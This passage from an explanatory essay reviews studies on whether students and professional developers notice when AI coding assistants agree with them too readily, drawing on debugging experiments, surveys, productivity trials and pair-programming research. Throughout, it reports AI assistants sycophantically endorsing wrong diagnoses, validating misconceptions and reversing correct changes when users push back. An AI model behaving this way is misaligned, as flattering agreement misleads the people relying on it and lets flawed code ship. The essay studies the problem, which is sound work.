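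P5 and P6 were among the seven students who described the difference afterwards, yet both had overrelied on the validating chatbot. P5 asked it a question based on a misconception, received irrelevant code, took this as a sign of being on the right track, and spent several turns trying to get the code to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", P5 said. None of the students identified an occasion when the chatbot's agreement had led them to rely on it too much, though nobody had asked them to. Identifying such occasions is closer to what a developer would need to do than comparing two chatbots, and on this evidence the students were worse at it.

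The 71% could be too high or too low as a guide to ordinary work. The students exchanged only about 2 to 10 rounds of messages with each chatbot, and many who first said they had noticed nothing recalled some discrepancies when the interviewer pressed them. More of them might have noticed with more time. But the researchers also made the contrast unusually sharp, because one chatbot never corrected anybody while the other had notes on each student's mistakes that drew on the solutions. A developer who uses one assistant that sometimes objects would find the comparison harder and may never make it.

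It also matters whether people know what to look for. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated chatbots directly for sycophancy, and the average ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic bots differed by 2.32 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random rating of a highly sycophantic bot would be higher than one of a less sycophantic bot about 95% of the time. Participants also rated the highly sycophantic bots clearly higher on uncritical agreement. These conversations were about personal and moral matters, where the agreement may have been easier to spot than in a discussion of class weights. Still, the gap suggests that many of the students could have recognised the validating chatbot's behaviour if someone had asked them specifically about sycophancy.

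Bo and colleagues also tested whether students who knew more about machine learning, or who used chatbots more, were more likely to notice. Neither predicted noticing, but this was a very weak test because the statistical model had five predictors and only seven students had noticed. Its estimate for knowledge is compatible with either a large advantage or a large disadvantage. All the students were near the beginning of their training. P9 thought that people who know the field well can easily identify wrong answers, but couldn't tell in the experiment whether the answers were wrong.

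Frequent chatbot users seemed to be harmed less by the validating chatbot, judging by how accurate and well-placed their confidence was afterwards. Bo and colleagues take this as a sign that people can learn to cope with sycophancy. But their analysis had no separate term for chatbot use, so it can't distinguish people who resist an agreeable chatbot from people who learn more from any chatbot.

### Why a few replies reveal so little

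Suppose the developer thinks her assistant is equally likely to approve everything or to approve only sound proposals. She also knows from experience that 75% of her proposals are sound. An assistant that approves everything will certainly approve the next one, while a discerning assistant has a 75% chance of approving it. An approval therefore raises the chance that the assistant approves everything only from 50% to 57%, but it raises her confidence in the proposal from 75% to 86%.

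A run of approvals is more informative. After ten in a row, the chance that the assistant approves everything is about 95%. But her confidence in each of the ten proposals has fallen back to about 76%, almost what it was before she asked. She has learned that the approvals were almost no evidence that the proposals were good. In practice this would take her longer, because real assistants sometimes object.

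*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a similar problem formally. The user in the model knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to infer both the facts and the degree of sycophancy from its responses. This knowledge makes users less likely to spiral into confident false beliefs, but it doesn't eliminate the risk, even though they reason perfectly and know the chatbot's strategy.

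Real people may benefit even less from a warning. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 participants discussed interpersonal conflicts with an AI. More explicit labels lowered their trust in a sycophantic AI and made it seem less objective, but it still influenced them as much as before. The participants had no equivalent of a log file or a failing test to consult. A developer who becomes suspicious of her assistant can check the cache, but her suspicion will help only if she does.

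### Developers working on code they know

In *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues observed 19 professional developers at Microsoft, 14 of whom had at least six years' experience. The developers worked on 33 open issues, mostly bugs and feature requests, in open-source repositories they had already contributed to. They used the coding agent in Cursor, a code editor, and thought aloud while they worked. Only three had used Cursor before. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was current in early 2025 but is now several generations old.

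The researchers saw the agent agree with whatever the developer had said in the latest prompt, and some developers remarked on it. "If I say that 'your change is wrong', it will revert that change", P15 said, adding that this made the agent hard to trust. P16 wrote afterwards that the agent was easily confused and could mislead a developer. Developers also became hesitant when the agent's later explanation of a fix seemed to contradict its first. The researchers had told everyone to concentrate on the issue and not on assessing the AI, so these remarks are some evidence that professionals notice the behaviour without being asked to look for it.

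However, they noticed a change of position. A developer can see one only by pushing back, or at least asking about the same thing twice, and remembering the first answer. That is a good way to catch capitulation, but it would not have helped with the checkout page, where the assistant accepts the race condition at once and has no earlier position to abandon. A reversal also does not show which answer was wrong. If P15's objections were correct, the agent was right to revert its changes, and its only fault was that it would probably have done the same for a bad objection.

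Another developer, P8, became sceptical because the agent's explanation of the code seemed to contradict comments by one of the project's maintainers. P8 could compare the agent's answer with a source outside the conversation, and so didn't need to catch the agent contradicting itself.

Kumar and colleagues don't say how many of the 19 developers noticed the agreement, and their method could not have produced a detection rate. They planted no errors in the agent's answers, so nobody knows how many wrong endorsements the developers received. They counted an issue as solved when the developer was satisfied with the patch, which happened for 16 of 29 issues, excluding those abandoned for outside reasons. If the agent had endorsed a wrong diagnosis and the developer was satisfied with the resulting patch, the issue would have counted as solved. The company was also promoting AI products, which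 may have made its employees more forgiving, or more careful about what they said on a recorded call.

P18 tried to avoid prompting the agent to agree, rather than detect when it agreed too readily. "I don't want to give it the answer", P18 explained, and asked questions that invited the agent to challenge P18's opinions, such as whether a change had any negative consequences. P18 solved the issue and also found unnecessary type checks in the code. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents designed to challenge developers could increase trust and lead to better solutions. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one developer, who might have done as well without these questions. An agent asked for negative consequences will also tend to list some even for a good change, so the developer still has to judge the objections.

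Newer models still defer to the latest request, as the refactoring experiment by Jiang and colleagues showed. But it seems no researchers have yet given professional developers wrong endorsements at known points and counted how many they challenged.

There is more evidence on how professionals intend to work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which combines observations with a survey, reports that experienced developers preferred to stay in control when brainstorming with agents and treated the agents' ideas as inspiration. Five observed developers and 12 survey respondents took this view. "You still do have to think about it yourself", one of them said. This is harder to do when the assistant agrees, because it gives the developer no alternative to weigh against her own idea.

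Engineers also seem to check some things more than others. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) found that software engineers generally evaluated a model's outputs appropriately but increasingly turned to language models first when they needed information. An engineer with these habits might review the lock carefully and find it correctly written. She would be less likely to have first asked a colleague or read the caching documentation, either of which could have told her she didn't need a lock.

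### Tone as a warning sign

Twelve of the students in the debugging experiment recalled chatbots in everyday life that had given inconsistent answers to keep agreeing. Three of them, P13, P15 and P17, associated an upbeat, agreeable tone with wrong answers and treated that tone as a warning sign. P13 said, "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt".

None of these three was among the seven who recognised the agreement in the experiment. P13, who would have preferred a rude chatbot, was the student who blamed the poor session on uninformed questions. Having met the problem before did not seem to help much. Four of the 12 students with stories about over-agreeable chatbots recognised the agreement, compared with three of the other 12. The numbers are tiny, but there is no reason here to expect people who complain about agreeable chatbots to be better at recognising one.

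The three had few clues, because the researchers had tried to keep the tone of the two chatbots similar. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also gave identical instructions on tone to an AI that affirmed users' views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Some people also find an agreeable tone helpful. P8 and P23 in the debugging experiment said that a friendly chatbot encouraged them to ask questions.

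Tone also made little difference to how much agreement swayed people. In the version of their study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues had 804 people imagine themselves in a personal conflict and read an AI's reply. The reply either endorsed their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong, in a tone that was either warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. People who read an endorsement were much more convinced that they were in the right, and tone had no significant effect on this. If the same is true of code, a developer who tells her assistant to drop the pleasantries will be just as likely to believe it when it endorses her wrong diagnosis.

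People can take a neutral manner as a sign of quality. Participants in these experiments often called the agreeing AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues found no difference in how often people described the agreeing and disagreeing AIs this way. Participants apparently expected an AI to be objective and kept believing it was, whichever side it took. In a further experiment with 801 people, endorsement had a stronger effect on those who considered the adviser more objective. It isn't clear which came first, because people may have called the adviser objective after finding its advice convincing.

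Cheng and colleagues also didn't include a neutral reply for comparison, because they had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. This matters for coding assistants, which can carry out a request without commenting on it. If developers read noncommittal replies the same way, a developer whose assistant writes the lock without mentioning the diagnosis will probably assume it agrees with the diagnosis. These findings concern interpersonal conflicts, though, and an engineer may be less attached to her theory of a bug than people are to their side of a conflict.

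### What users say gives agreement away

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how people on Reddit say they recognise sycophancy. It draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, collected by searching r/ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy. Users described four main cues. The last column of the table covers how well each would work in a conversation about code.

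| Cue | What users described | What a developer could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Praise at the start of nearly every reply | A wrong endorsement in a plain tone |
| Their own knowledge | Approval of work or ideas they knew to be weak | A mistake that she believes herself |
| Another source | Criticism from a different model, a search or a book | A mistake that both sources make |
| Inconsistency | A reversal when they pushed back or rephrased the question | An endorsement that she never questions |

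A user's own knowledge, when she has it, is probably the most dependable way to notice unwarranted agreement. Somebody who knows that an essay is poor can tell that praise for it is undeserved. But unwarranted agreement does the most harm when the user believes the wrong claim, and then her own knowledge misleads her. A developer who wrongly blames a checkout bug on a race between two threads would have to know something else that doesn't fit, for example that the old price stays on the page for hours after the last update. A race would not easily explain that.

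Asking another model has a similar weakness. If the developer pastes in the same request to add a lock and fix the race, the second model gets the same false premise as the first, so its agreement is weaker evidence than she might think. It helps to give the second model the symptom without her theory of the cause.

Reports like these show which cues people use, but they can't show how often the cues work. Two developers could post the same three complaints about wrong endorsements, even if one received three wrong endorsements and caught them all, while the other received 30 and caught three. Their hit rates would be 100% and 10%. The second developer can't post about the 27 she missed, because she doesn't know about them.

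The complaints may also be mistaken. When a user accuses ChatGPT of agreeing with everything, forum readers usually can't tell whether its answer was wrong. To calculate a false-alarm rate, researchers would also need to count the times ChatGPT was right to agree and the user accepted its answer, but people rarely post about those.

Using keyword counts, Noshin and colleagues estimate, for instance, that about 8% of the discussions concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy, and that 1.3% reported a loss of trust. These figures measure what people discussed in posts from one forum, found by searching for sycophancy, and few of the posts were about programming.

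Surveys of developers have the same problem. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 99.1% of respondents said they had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 78.5% said this had happened more than once or twice. Not all of these bugs will have involved an assistant agreeing with a wrong idea. The survey also leaves out mistakes that nobody has found yet and those that developers caught before accepting the code. After a year of daily use, a developer who catches 19 mistakes in 20 and one who catches 4 in 20 would probably both say they had accepted buggy code at least once.

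## Whether experience makes engineers better at noticing

Experienced engineers have more of the knowledge needed to spot a wrong endorsement. An engineer who has maintained the checkout page for five years may remember that it reads prices from a cache. If her assistant agrees that a stale price is due to a race condition, she can check that explanation against what she knows about the cache, while a newcomer to the code has only the assistant's reply.

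The problem is that she made the diagnosis herself. She may have fixed three race conditions in the past year, so a fourth seems likely. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, affects how she sees the bug before the assistant replies. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output without good evidence that it is reliable, affects how she takes the reply. If the assistant objects, confirmation bias inclines her to keep her diagnosis while automation bias inclines her to accept the objection, but if it agrees, both incline her to accept its answer.

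Experience also changes how many wrong endorsements a developer receives. Suppose an experienced engineer and a beginner each bring 100 proposals to the assistant from the earlier example, which endorses 93% of sound proposals and 80% of flawed ones. If 95 of the engineer's proposals are sound, she gets about 92 endorsements, of which 4 are wrong. If 50 of the beginner's are sound, the beginner gets about 87, of which 40 are wrong. Suppose the engineer then challenges 1 of her 4 wrong endorsements and the beginner challenges 30 of the 40. She misses 3 flawed proposals and the beginner misses 10, so her code will be better, even though her hit rate is 25% and the beginner's is 75%. Better results with an assistant therefore don't show that experienced engineers are better at noticing when it wrongly agrees.

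### Three kinds of experience

An engineer may have experience with a particular codebase, with programming in general, or with AI assistants, and these don't always go together. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), for example, counts a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust as a beginner at that task. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, a study of developers in Bangladesh, one developer with fourteen years' experience said "I can feel I don't have much AI literacy". Another, with more than twenty, called an early session with a coding agent "humbling".

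Each kind of experience should help with different mistakes. Knowledge of the codebase would reveal the cache. General programming skill would help an engineer see that the symptoms don't fit a race condition, even in unfamiliar code. Long use of assistants might teach her that asking for a lock usually produces one, whatever the fault. The Microsoft developers who saw their agent reverse itself on demand knew their repositories well, but most had never used that agent, so long practice with a tool doesn't seem necessary for noticing when it gives in. The small debugging experiment with students found no link between noticing and either subject knowledge or chatbot use.

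Coding agents also make it harder to tell who knows a codebase. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, researchers watched 14 developers build a small web application with their usual AI tools. Midway through, they asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of it. Developers who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three who hadn't could not find it. Two others had typed almost nothing but were just as quick, because their teams' standing instructions had made the agent use a structure they knew. Job title and years of experience mattered less than whether the developer had written the code, read it deliberately or recognised its layout. An engineer who has spent a year directing an agent's work on a service may therefore know it less well than her record suggests.

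### Seven students and seven professionals

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, looked for biases in developers' everyday work by watching seven students and seven professionals for an hour each. All had at least three years' experience, and they thought aloud while working on their own projects with assistants of their choice. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing code or writing a prompt, and labelled each for signs of 15 categories of bias.

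Two categories are especially relevant to unwarranted agreement. Belief confirmation means choosing options or interpreting information in ways that fit prior beliefs. Suggester preference means favouring suggestions from an automated source without evidence that it performs better. The table covers the 808 actions that involved AI, and one action can have several labels. The last row is calculated from the other totals.

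| Label | Actions | Share of AI actions | Later undone or discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief confirmation | 77 | 9.5% | 34% |
| Suggester preference | 102 | 12.6% | 22% |
| At least one bias | 456 | 56.4% | 30% |
| No bias | 352 | 43.6% | 29% |

Zhou and colleagues state in their abstract that 56.4% of all biased actions involved AI, but the counts in their results show that 56.4% of AI actions were labeled as biased. AI actions made up 46% of the biased ones (456 of 983). The researchers also found bias in 44% of the actions that didn't involve AI.

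Zhou and colleagues report no comparison between students and professionals, but their list of participants who showed belief confirmation includes six of the seven professionals and two of the seven students. This fits the worry that experienced people arrive with firmer beliefs. However, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in ten. Four of the students were also frequent AI users, while none of the professionals were, so unfamiliarity with assistants could explain the gap as easily as professional experience.

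Prior beliefs misled the professionals in some of the sessions. P12 got an error from file-reading code that ChatGPT had written. She blamed the environment and kept duplicating the same block until she saw that the file path was wrong. P8 received a faulty debugging answer early on, and his scepticism led him to dismiss the correct one when ChatGPT later gave it, saying "It seems like it's just providing the same thing again".

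Other labels are harder to accept. P10 wanted to use the charting library Chart.js, and he accepted ChatGPT's suggestion of it because it was popular and already in his mind. Choosing a familiar, popular tool is often sensible. It is a bias only if a better choice was available and P10 had reason to look for one, which an observer can rarely establish. Experts are especially hard to judge because they can recognise a good suggestion at a glance, which may look to an observer like accepting it without thought.

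The researchers settled their labels by discussion and don't report how often two of them agreed beforehand. One way to check the labels is to see whether developers later undid the actions labelled as biased. They undid 30% of the biased AI actions and 29% of the others, so the label as a whole is almost no help in identifying which decisions went wrong. The label for fixation, which means sticking to an initial assumption despite new evidence, was more informative, since developers undid 43% of those actions. But developers don't undo mistakes they never discover, so the low undo rate for suggester preference could mean either that the suggestions were mostly good or that people who accept suggestions without checking seldom learn that they were bad.

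Keeping the difficult work for themselves did not prevent bias in developers either. Zhou and colleagues found that developers who gave the assistant demanding tasks tended to be too optimistic about it, while those who gave it only routine tasks tended to overvalue their own judgement and stick to it. An engineer in the second group might never ask an assistant to diagnose a bug, but she would be the most likely to tell it her own diagnosis, such as a race condition.

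Developers also seem to misjudge which biases are common. In a follow-up survey of 22 other developers, more than half thought that developers often or always stick with default options or see meaningful connections where there are none. The researchers saw neither bias in the 14 sessions, though they might have in longer ones.

### Who reads every line

A simpler question is how carefully developers check the code they accept. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* surveyed 116 people, mostly software engineers but including 13 students. A quarter said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it. Another 45% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and the rest skimmed it or ran it straight away.

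Between 10 and 13% of people in each group with up to seven years of programming experience read thoroughly, compared with 50% of those with 8 to 15 years and 53% of those with more. That is about 8 of the 72 people with up to seven years of experience and 21 of the 41 with eight or more.

If experience steadily taught people to check, checking should increase gradually with years of experience instead of jumping. People with eight or more years learned to program before AI assistants were common, so they may have kept their habits from that time. They may also be more likely to hold jobs in which they are responsible for other people's code. If old habits explain the jump, today's juniors won't necessarily become careful readers by 2034. The survey data can't separate these explanations, and they are based on what people said they did instead of observations of how they read.

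Respondents who said they read code more carefully were much less likely to accept it because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship) or because the assistant presented it confidently (−0.62). They also reported accepting fewer bugs (−0.53). Years of experience was much more weakly correlated with careful reading (0.27) and with accepting confident answers (−0.26). All these answers come from the same questionnaire, so people who think of themselves as careful may have answered every question to match.

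Careful reading didn't catch every bug. All but one of the respondents (99.1%) had accepted AI-written code that later revealed a subtle bug, so at least 40 of the 41 people with eight or more years' experience had done so. Yet half of those 41 said they read every line, and the group had had more years of programming in which to learn what such bugs look like. Reading every line would also do little to protect against a wrong diagnosis, since nothing in the lock's code points to the cache.

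Experience does not remove automation bias either. One respondent, whom the researchers describe as experienced, merged a change after only skimming it because the model had explained it so confidently and listed the edge cases it supposedly handled. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me", the respondent wrote, "and that's exactly the trap." The respondent recognized the problem only afterwards.

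Some developers notice a problem and accept the work anyway. P1, a junior developer who paid for the agent's output by the token, accepted code he had doubts about because discarding it would waste the money he had already spent. He planned to fix any bugs later. Researchers who measured detection by counting the answers he challenged would record this as a miss, though he may have judged the code correctly.

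Senior developers may do better by limiting the damage from missed errors. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* summarises a 2026 study by Feng, Yun and Wang in which seniors delegated small, testable tasks, while juniors swung between relying on AI too much and resisting it defensively. The swing suggests that juniors' hit rates and false-alarm rates rise and fall together, as they would if their general trust in AI changed but their ability to pick out wrong answers did not. The seniors' habit would help even an engineer who was no better at noticing errors. For example, if she first asked the agent only to record each price update with its time, the log would soon provide evidence against a race condition.

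### How well developers judge their own work with AI

Engineers who knew they missed many errors could at least check more. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial relevant to this kind of self-knowledge. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. METR (2026) gives the measured result in a later update, and *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) recounts the developers' own estimates.

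| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| What the developers expected beforehand | 24% less |
| What they believed afterwards | 20% less |
| What the researchers measured | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. But the developers' estimate after the trial was wrong by 39 percentage points, and doing the work had barely changed their estimate. They met two of the three standards for expertise, since they were skilled programmers and knew the code they were working on.

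The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. In August that year, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no change (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%). METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than these estimates suggest. The optimism of developers in the first trial was still mistaken at the time, though it may be justified now.

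In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, what they gained from AI. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026). Both answers can be true, because people also use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building a dashboard. But no one timed the respondents' work, so the survey can't show whether developers have become better at judging their speed.

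Developers can misjudge how much AI helps on average and still know which tasks it helps with more. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the second experiment and estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, against 6% overall. If this difference is real, the developers could partly predict where AI would save more time. Similarly, an engineer who trusts her assistant's endorsements too much on every question can still direct her checking well if she trusts them least where they are most often wrong.

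That developers misjudge their speed is only indirect evidence that they miss false agreement. A developer can only guess how long a task would have taken without AI, but she can look at the cache to find out whether her checkout bug is a race. She might therefore be badly wrong about the time saved and still check the diagnosis carefully. The METR trial does show that experts can finish a piece of work with a mistaken impression of how it went, so an engineer's confidence that she would notice a wrong endorsement isn't good evidence that she would.

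Burelli and colleagues found a closer match between perception and performance, but in students. They gave 60 students two 20-minute Java tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without, then graded the programs and had the students rate how well they had done. The ratings tracked the grades, and the researchers concluded that developers can still assess their performance accurately when they use AI.

The estimates are less reassuring. Without AI, students who rated themselves highly had about 3.1 times the odds of an above-median grade compared with those who didn't. With AI, the ratio was only about 1.4, calculated by combining the main effect and the interaction from the same statistical model. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish whether AI made self-assessment worse.

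The students also wore sensors. On the first task, a brain-wave measure that rises with mental effort was lower when they had ChatGPT, which fits with them leaving some of the thinking to it. The effect was small, with AI use and task order together explaining about 2% of the variation. Undergraduates and graduate students showed the same pattern, but none were professionals and the gap in experience was narrow.

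Making less effort could matter more over a career than in a 20-minute task. Burelli and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI assistance on unfamiliar coding tasks lowered people's later skill scores by 17%. Engineers who learn this way may reach ten years' experience with less of the knowledge they need to notice when an assistant wrongly agrees with them.

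### Approving more and interrupting more

Experience with AI and knowledge of code could have different effects on how engineers check an assistant's work. In a 2025 study that Burelli and colleagues cite, Lee and colleagues found that people with more confidence in generative AI put less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own ability at a task put in more. An engineer who has used an assistant successfully for a year will probably have gained both kinds of confidence.

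By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, such as running a command, but users can let it proceed automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found from usage data that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used the tool around 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

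Anthropic's summary, reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, describes experienced users switching from reviewing each action to stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that they don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, since the intervention rate nearly doubled but rose by only four turns in a hundred. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so part of the rise may be objections they would previously have made by refusing approval. Part of the increase in automatic approval may also come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they learn the product.

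How often users interrupt an agent doesn't measure how well they notice its mistakes, because the data don't show whether the agent was wrong. A user may stop it because she has spotted a false assumption or remembered another requirement. If experienced users interrupt twice as often, they may be catching a larger share of its errors, stopping it more often when it is right, or both. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which could mean that the agent needed less correction or that people had become less watchful. A user also has little reason to interrupt an agent that is acting on her own wrong diagnosis, since it is doing what she asked.

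Automatic approval matters more when each request leads to more work. For its report on expertise, Anthropic had a model rate users' knowledge of the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while a typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts therefore had roughly five times as much text to check per prompt, and a false premise in the prompt could affect more actions.

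Experts got better results than novices. Novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Knowing the task seemed to matter more than working as a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

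The recovery figures suggest that expertise helps once something has visibly gone wrong. They are weaker evidence on whether it helps an engineer notice an error, partly because of how the model rated expertise. One of its three signals was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. People who catch the agent's mistakes were therefore more likely to be rated as experts, so the ratings can't show independently that experts catch more. The measure of success can also miss errors the user didn't notice, because it relies on evidence such as passing tests, committed code and the user's confirmation that the work succeeded. If the engineer with the stale price accepted the lock, saw the tests pass and committed the change, her session would probably count as a verified success.

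## Discussing code with an assistant and with a human partner

Suppose the developer with the stale price had been working with a colleague when she proposed the lock. In pair programming, two developers share one computer. The driver writes the code while the navigator watches, asks questions and suggests changes, and they swap roles from time to time. *Two Elements of Pair Programming Skill* (Zieris and Prechelt, 2021) quotes the software engineer Kent Beck describing it as "a dialog between two people". A navigator might have asked why a race would leave the old price on the page for hours. Objections like this are part of a partner's value, because the navigator isn't already committed to the driver's idea.

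A second person doesn't guarantee better code. A meta-analysis that Zieris and Prechelt cite found only weak average effects, with large differences between studies. How partners treat each other's ideas may explain some of those differences.

### How professional pairs disagree

*Managing Power Gaps as an Element of Pair Programming Skill* (Ververs, Berger and Prechelt, 2025) analysed 21 recorded sessions in which 22 developers at five German companies worked on real tasks. In one session, the driver was extending a test and had started a loop to search through some items. The partner said, "It should already have found exactly one", and the driver answered "Oh, right" and deleted the loop. An assistant given the half-written loop would probably have completed it.

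Some disagreements are never resolved. C3 liked to build checks into the code, while C4 preferred separate tests and begged C3 not to add the checks. C3 wrote four anyway, and C4 said with a smile, "We'll never agree on that." But C4 had also warned that the checks might have to be removed during testing, so both knew what to expect.

A developer can also object and then give way. When C2 began rewriting C1's work, C1 called the new approach "a bit cumbersome" but accepted it. This resembles capitulation because C1 had heard no new evidence, but C2 now knew about the doubt and could return to it later. An assistant that voiced a doubt before writing the lock would give the developer the same chance.

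### Partners who agree without judging

Human agreement can be just as uninformative as an assistant's. Elsewhere in the same session, C2 ignored several of C1's questions about the code and then proposed simply trying to implement the methods. C1 replied, "Yeah, sure". Zieris and Prechelt point out that C1 could not have assessed the proposal, since C2 had answered none of his questions. C2 did not notice this, despite six years of pair programming.

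Ververs and colleagues describe a longer case in which D3 was introducing a new colleague, D4, who turned out to know more about Java. D3 made fewer and fewer suggestions, always agreed with D4's, and finally refused the keyboard because he was "at the limits" of his knowledge. The researchers attribute this to a power gap, in which one partner feels he has less opportunity to take part. Lecturing, condescension or a difference in knowledge can cause such a gap.

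Developers can reject good objections for similar reasons. P1 argued that a test should use a stricter comparison that also checks the type of each value. P3, worn down by P1's lectures, kept interrupting and chose the looser comparison, which Ververs and colleagues consider the worse choice. After the session, P3 told P1 that he gave too many unwanted lectures. P1 answered that a partner sometimes doesn't know what to ask. They worked well together the next day.

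D3 visibly withdrew when he went quiet and slid the keyboard away. D4 offered it back several times until D3 took over and began asking questions again. An assistant, by contrast, can explain its agreement as fully when that agreement is uninformative as when it is informed. The agent in the Microsoft sessions also rarely discussed problems, according to *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), so a developer would not have learned much from its silence.

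These examples show what can happen in pairs, but not how often it happens. Both papers looked for sessions that went wrong, and they share several recordings, including the one of D3 and D4. The recordings date from 2006 to 2018, before developers had AI assistants.

### Accepting a suggestion without understanding it

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared human pairs with people using GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into code editors. The researchers randomly assigned 19 computer science students to work either in six pairs without AI or alone with Copilot. Everyone had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager, and those working alone thought aloud.

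The researchers divided the recordings into knowledge-transfer episodes, in which someone tries to fill a gap in their knowledge about one topic. They found 210 episodes in the human pairs (35 per session) and 126 with Copilot (18 per session). They classified each episode by how it ended. In an assimilation ending, the person understands what they have learned and might say "I get it" or restate the explanation in their own words. In a trust ending, the person accepts a contribution without fully understanding it, as in "If Copilot says so, it'll be right."

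Trust endings made up more than twice as large a share of episodes with Copilot as with human pairs. But the pairs had almost twice as many episodes per session, so Copilot users may have accepted only slightly more on trust in the same time. The clearer difference is that Copilot users had fewer of the other exchanges, such as the short questions and answers that pairs often used. Pairs, however, got sidetracked in about an eighth of their episodes, which almost never happened with Copilot.

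Some episodes may have ended in trust because of the setting. At the time, Copilot offered only inline suggestions, which appear in the editor as the user types, so participants had no convenient way to ask it for a reason. Nobody asks a person thinking aloud what she means by "fine", either. She may understand a suggestion without explaining it, and an annotator could easily label that as trust. One person annotated all the sessions, though four others checked a random sample. The statistical tests also compared 336 episodes from only 13 sessions, so one or two unusually trusting students could account for much of the difference.

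Accepting a suggestion on trust can also be the right decision. Most of the Copilot users didn't know the database library and forgot the command that saves changes. Copilot often suggested it, and they realised their other functions needed it too. The labels measure how well people understood a suggestion, but not whether it was correct.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game with one of two assistants. One was an agent that edited the code, showed each change for approval and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users built more accurate games but, despite the agent's summaries, scored much lower on questions about their own code.

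Students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less. But students who were already lost may have had little reason to read the edits, so this doesn't show that automatic acceptance caused the problem. The agent's users also did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was predicting how the site would behave if a piece of code changed, which is the type closest to diagnosing a bug. The other three partly tested memory of details a developer can look up, such as which functions the code contained.

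### Whose idea is it?

Welter and colleagues studied people accepting an assistant's ideas, which is the reverse of sycophancy, where the assistant accepts the person's. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports both behaviors among programmers debugging with AI. "Copy-pasters" asked for fixes and pasted them in with little thought, and "followers" tried the AI's suggestions one by one. "Prejudiced" users built their prompts around a theory they already held, and so steered the AI off course. The study was too small to estimate how common each type is.

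Being sceptical of an assistant's ideas does little to prevent the prejudiced user's mistake. An engineer might carefully examine the assistant's diagnosis of a race condition but let the same diagnosis pass if it was her own. She might not show the signs of trust that Welter and colleagues looked for. Since the explanation began as hers, she can restate it fluently, so the episode would probably count as assimilation even if the explanation is wrong.

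The two kinds of acceptance can reinforce each other. Suppose the assistant accepts the developer's theory of a race and says which two functions collide. She accepts this without tracing the functions because it fits her theory. In her next message, she writes that the collision is fixed and asks for the same lock on the discount page. She is now presenting the assistant's guess as fact, which makes an objection less likely. The diagnosis has become more detailed even though nobody has looked at the cache.

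P5, the student who kept trying to run the validating chatbot's irrelevant code, was caught in a similar loop. A human partner could have interrupted by doubting the original theory or by asking P5 what the new code was for.

### Two people working with one AI

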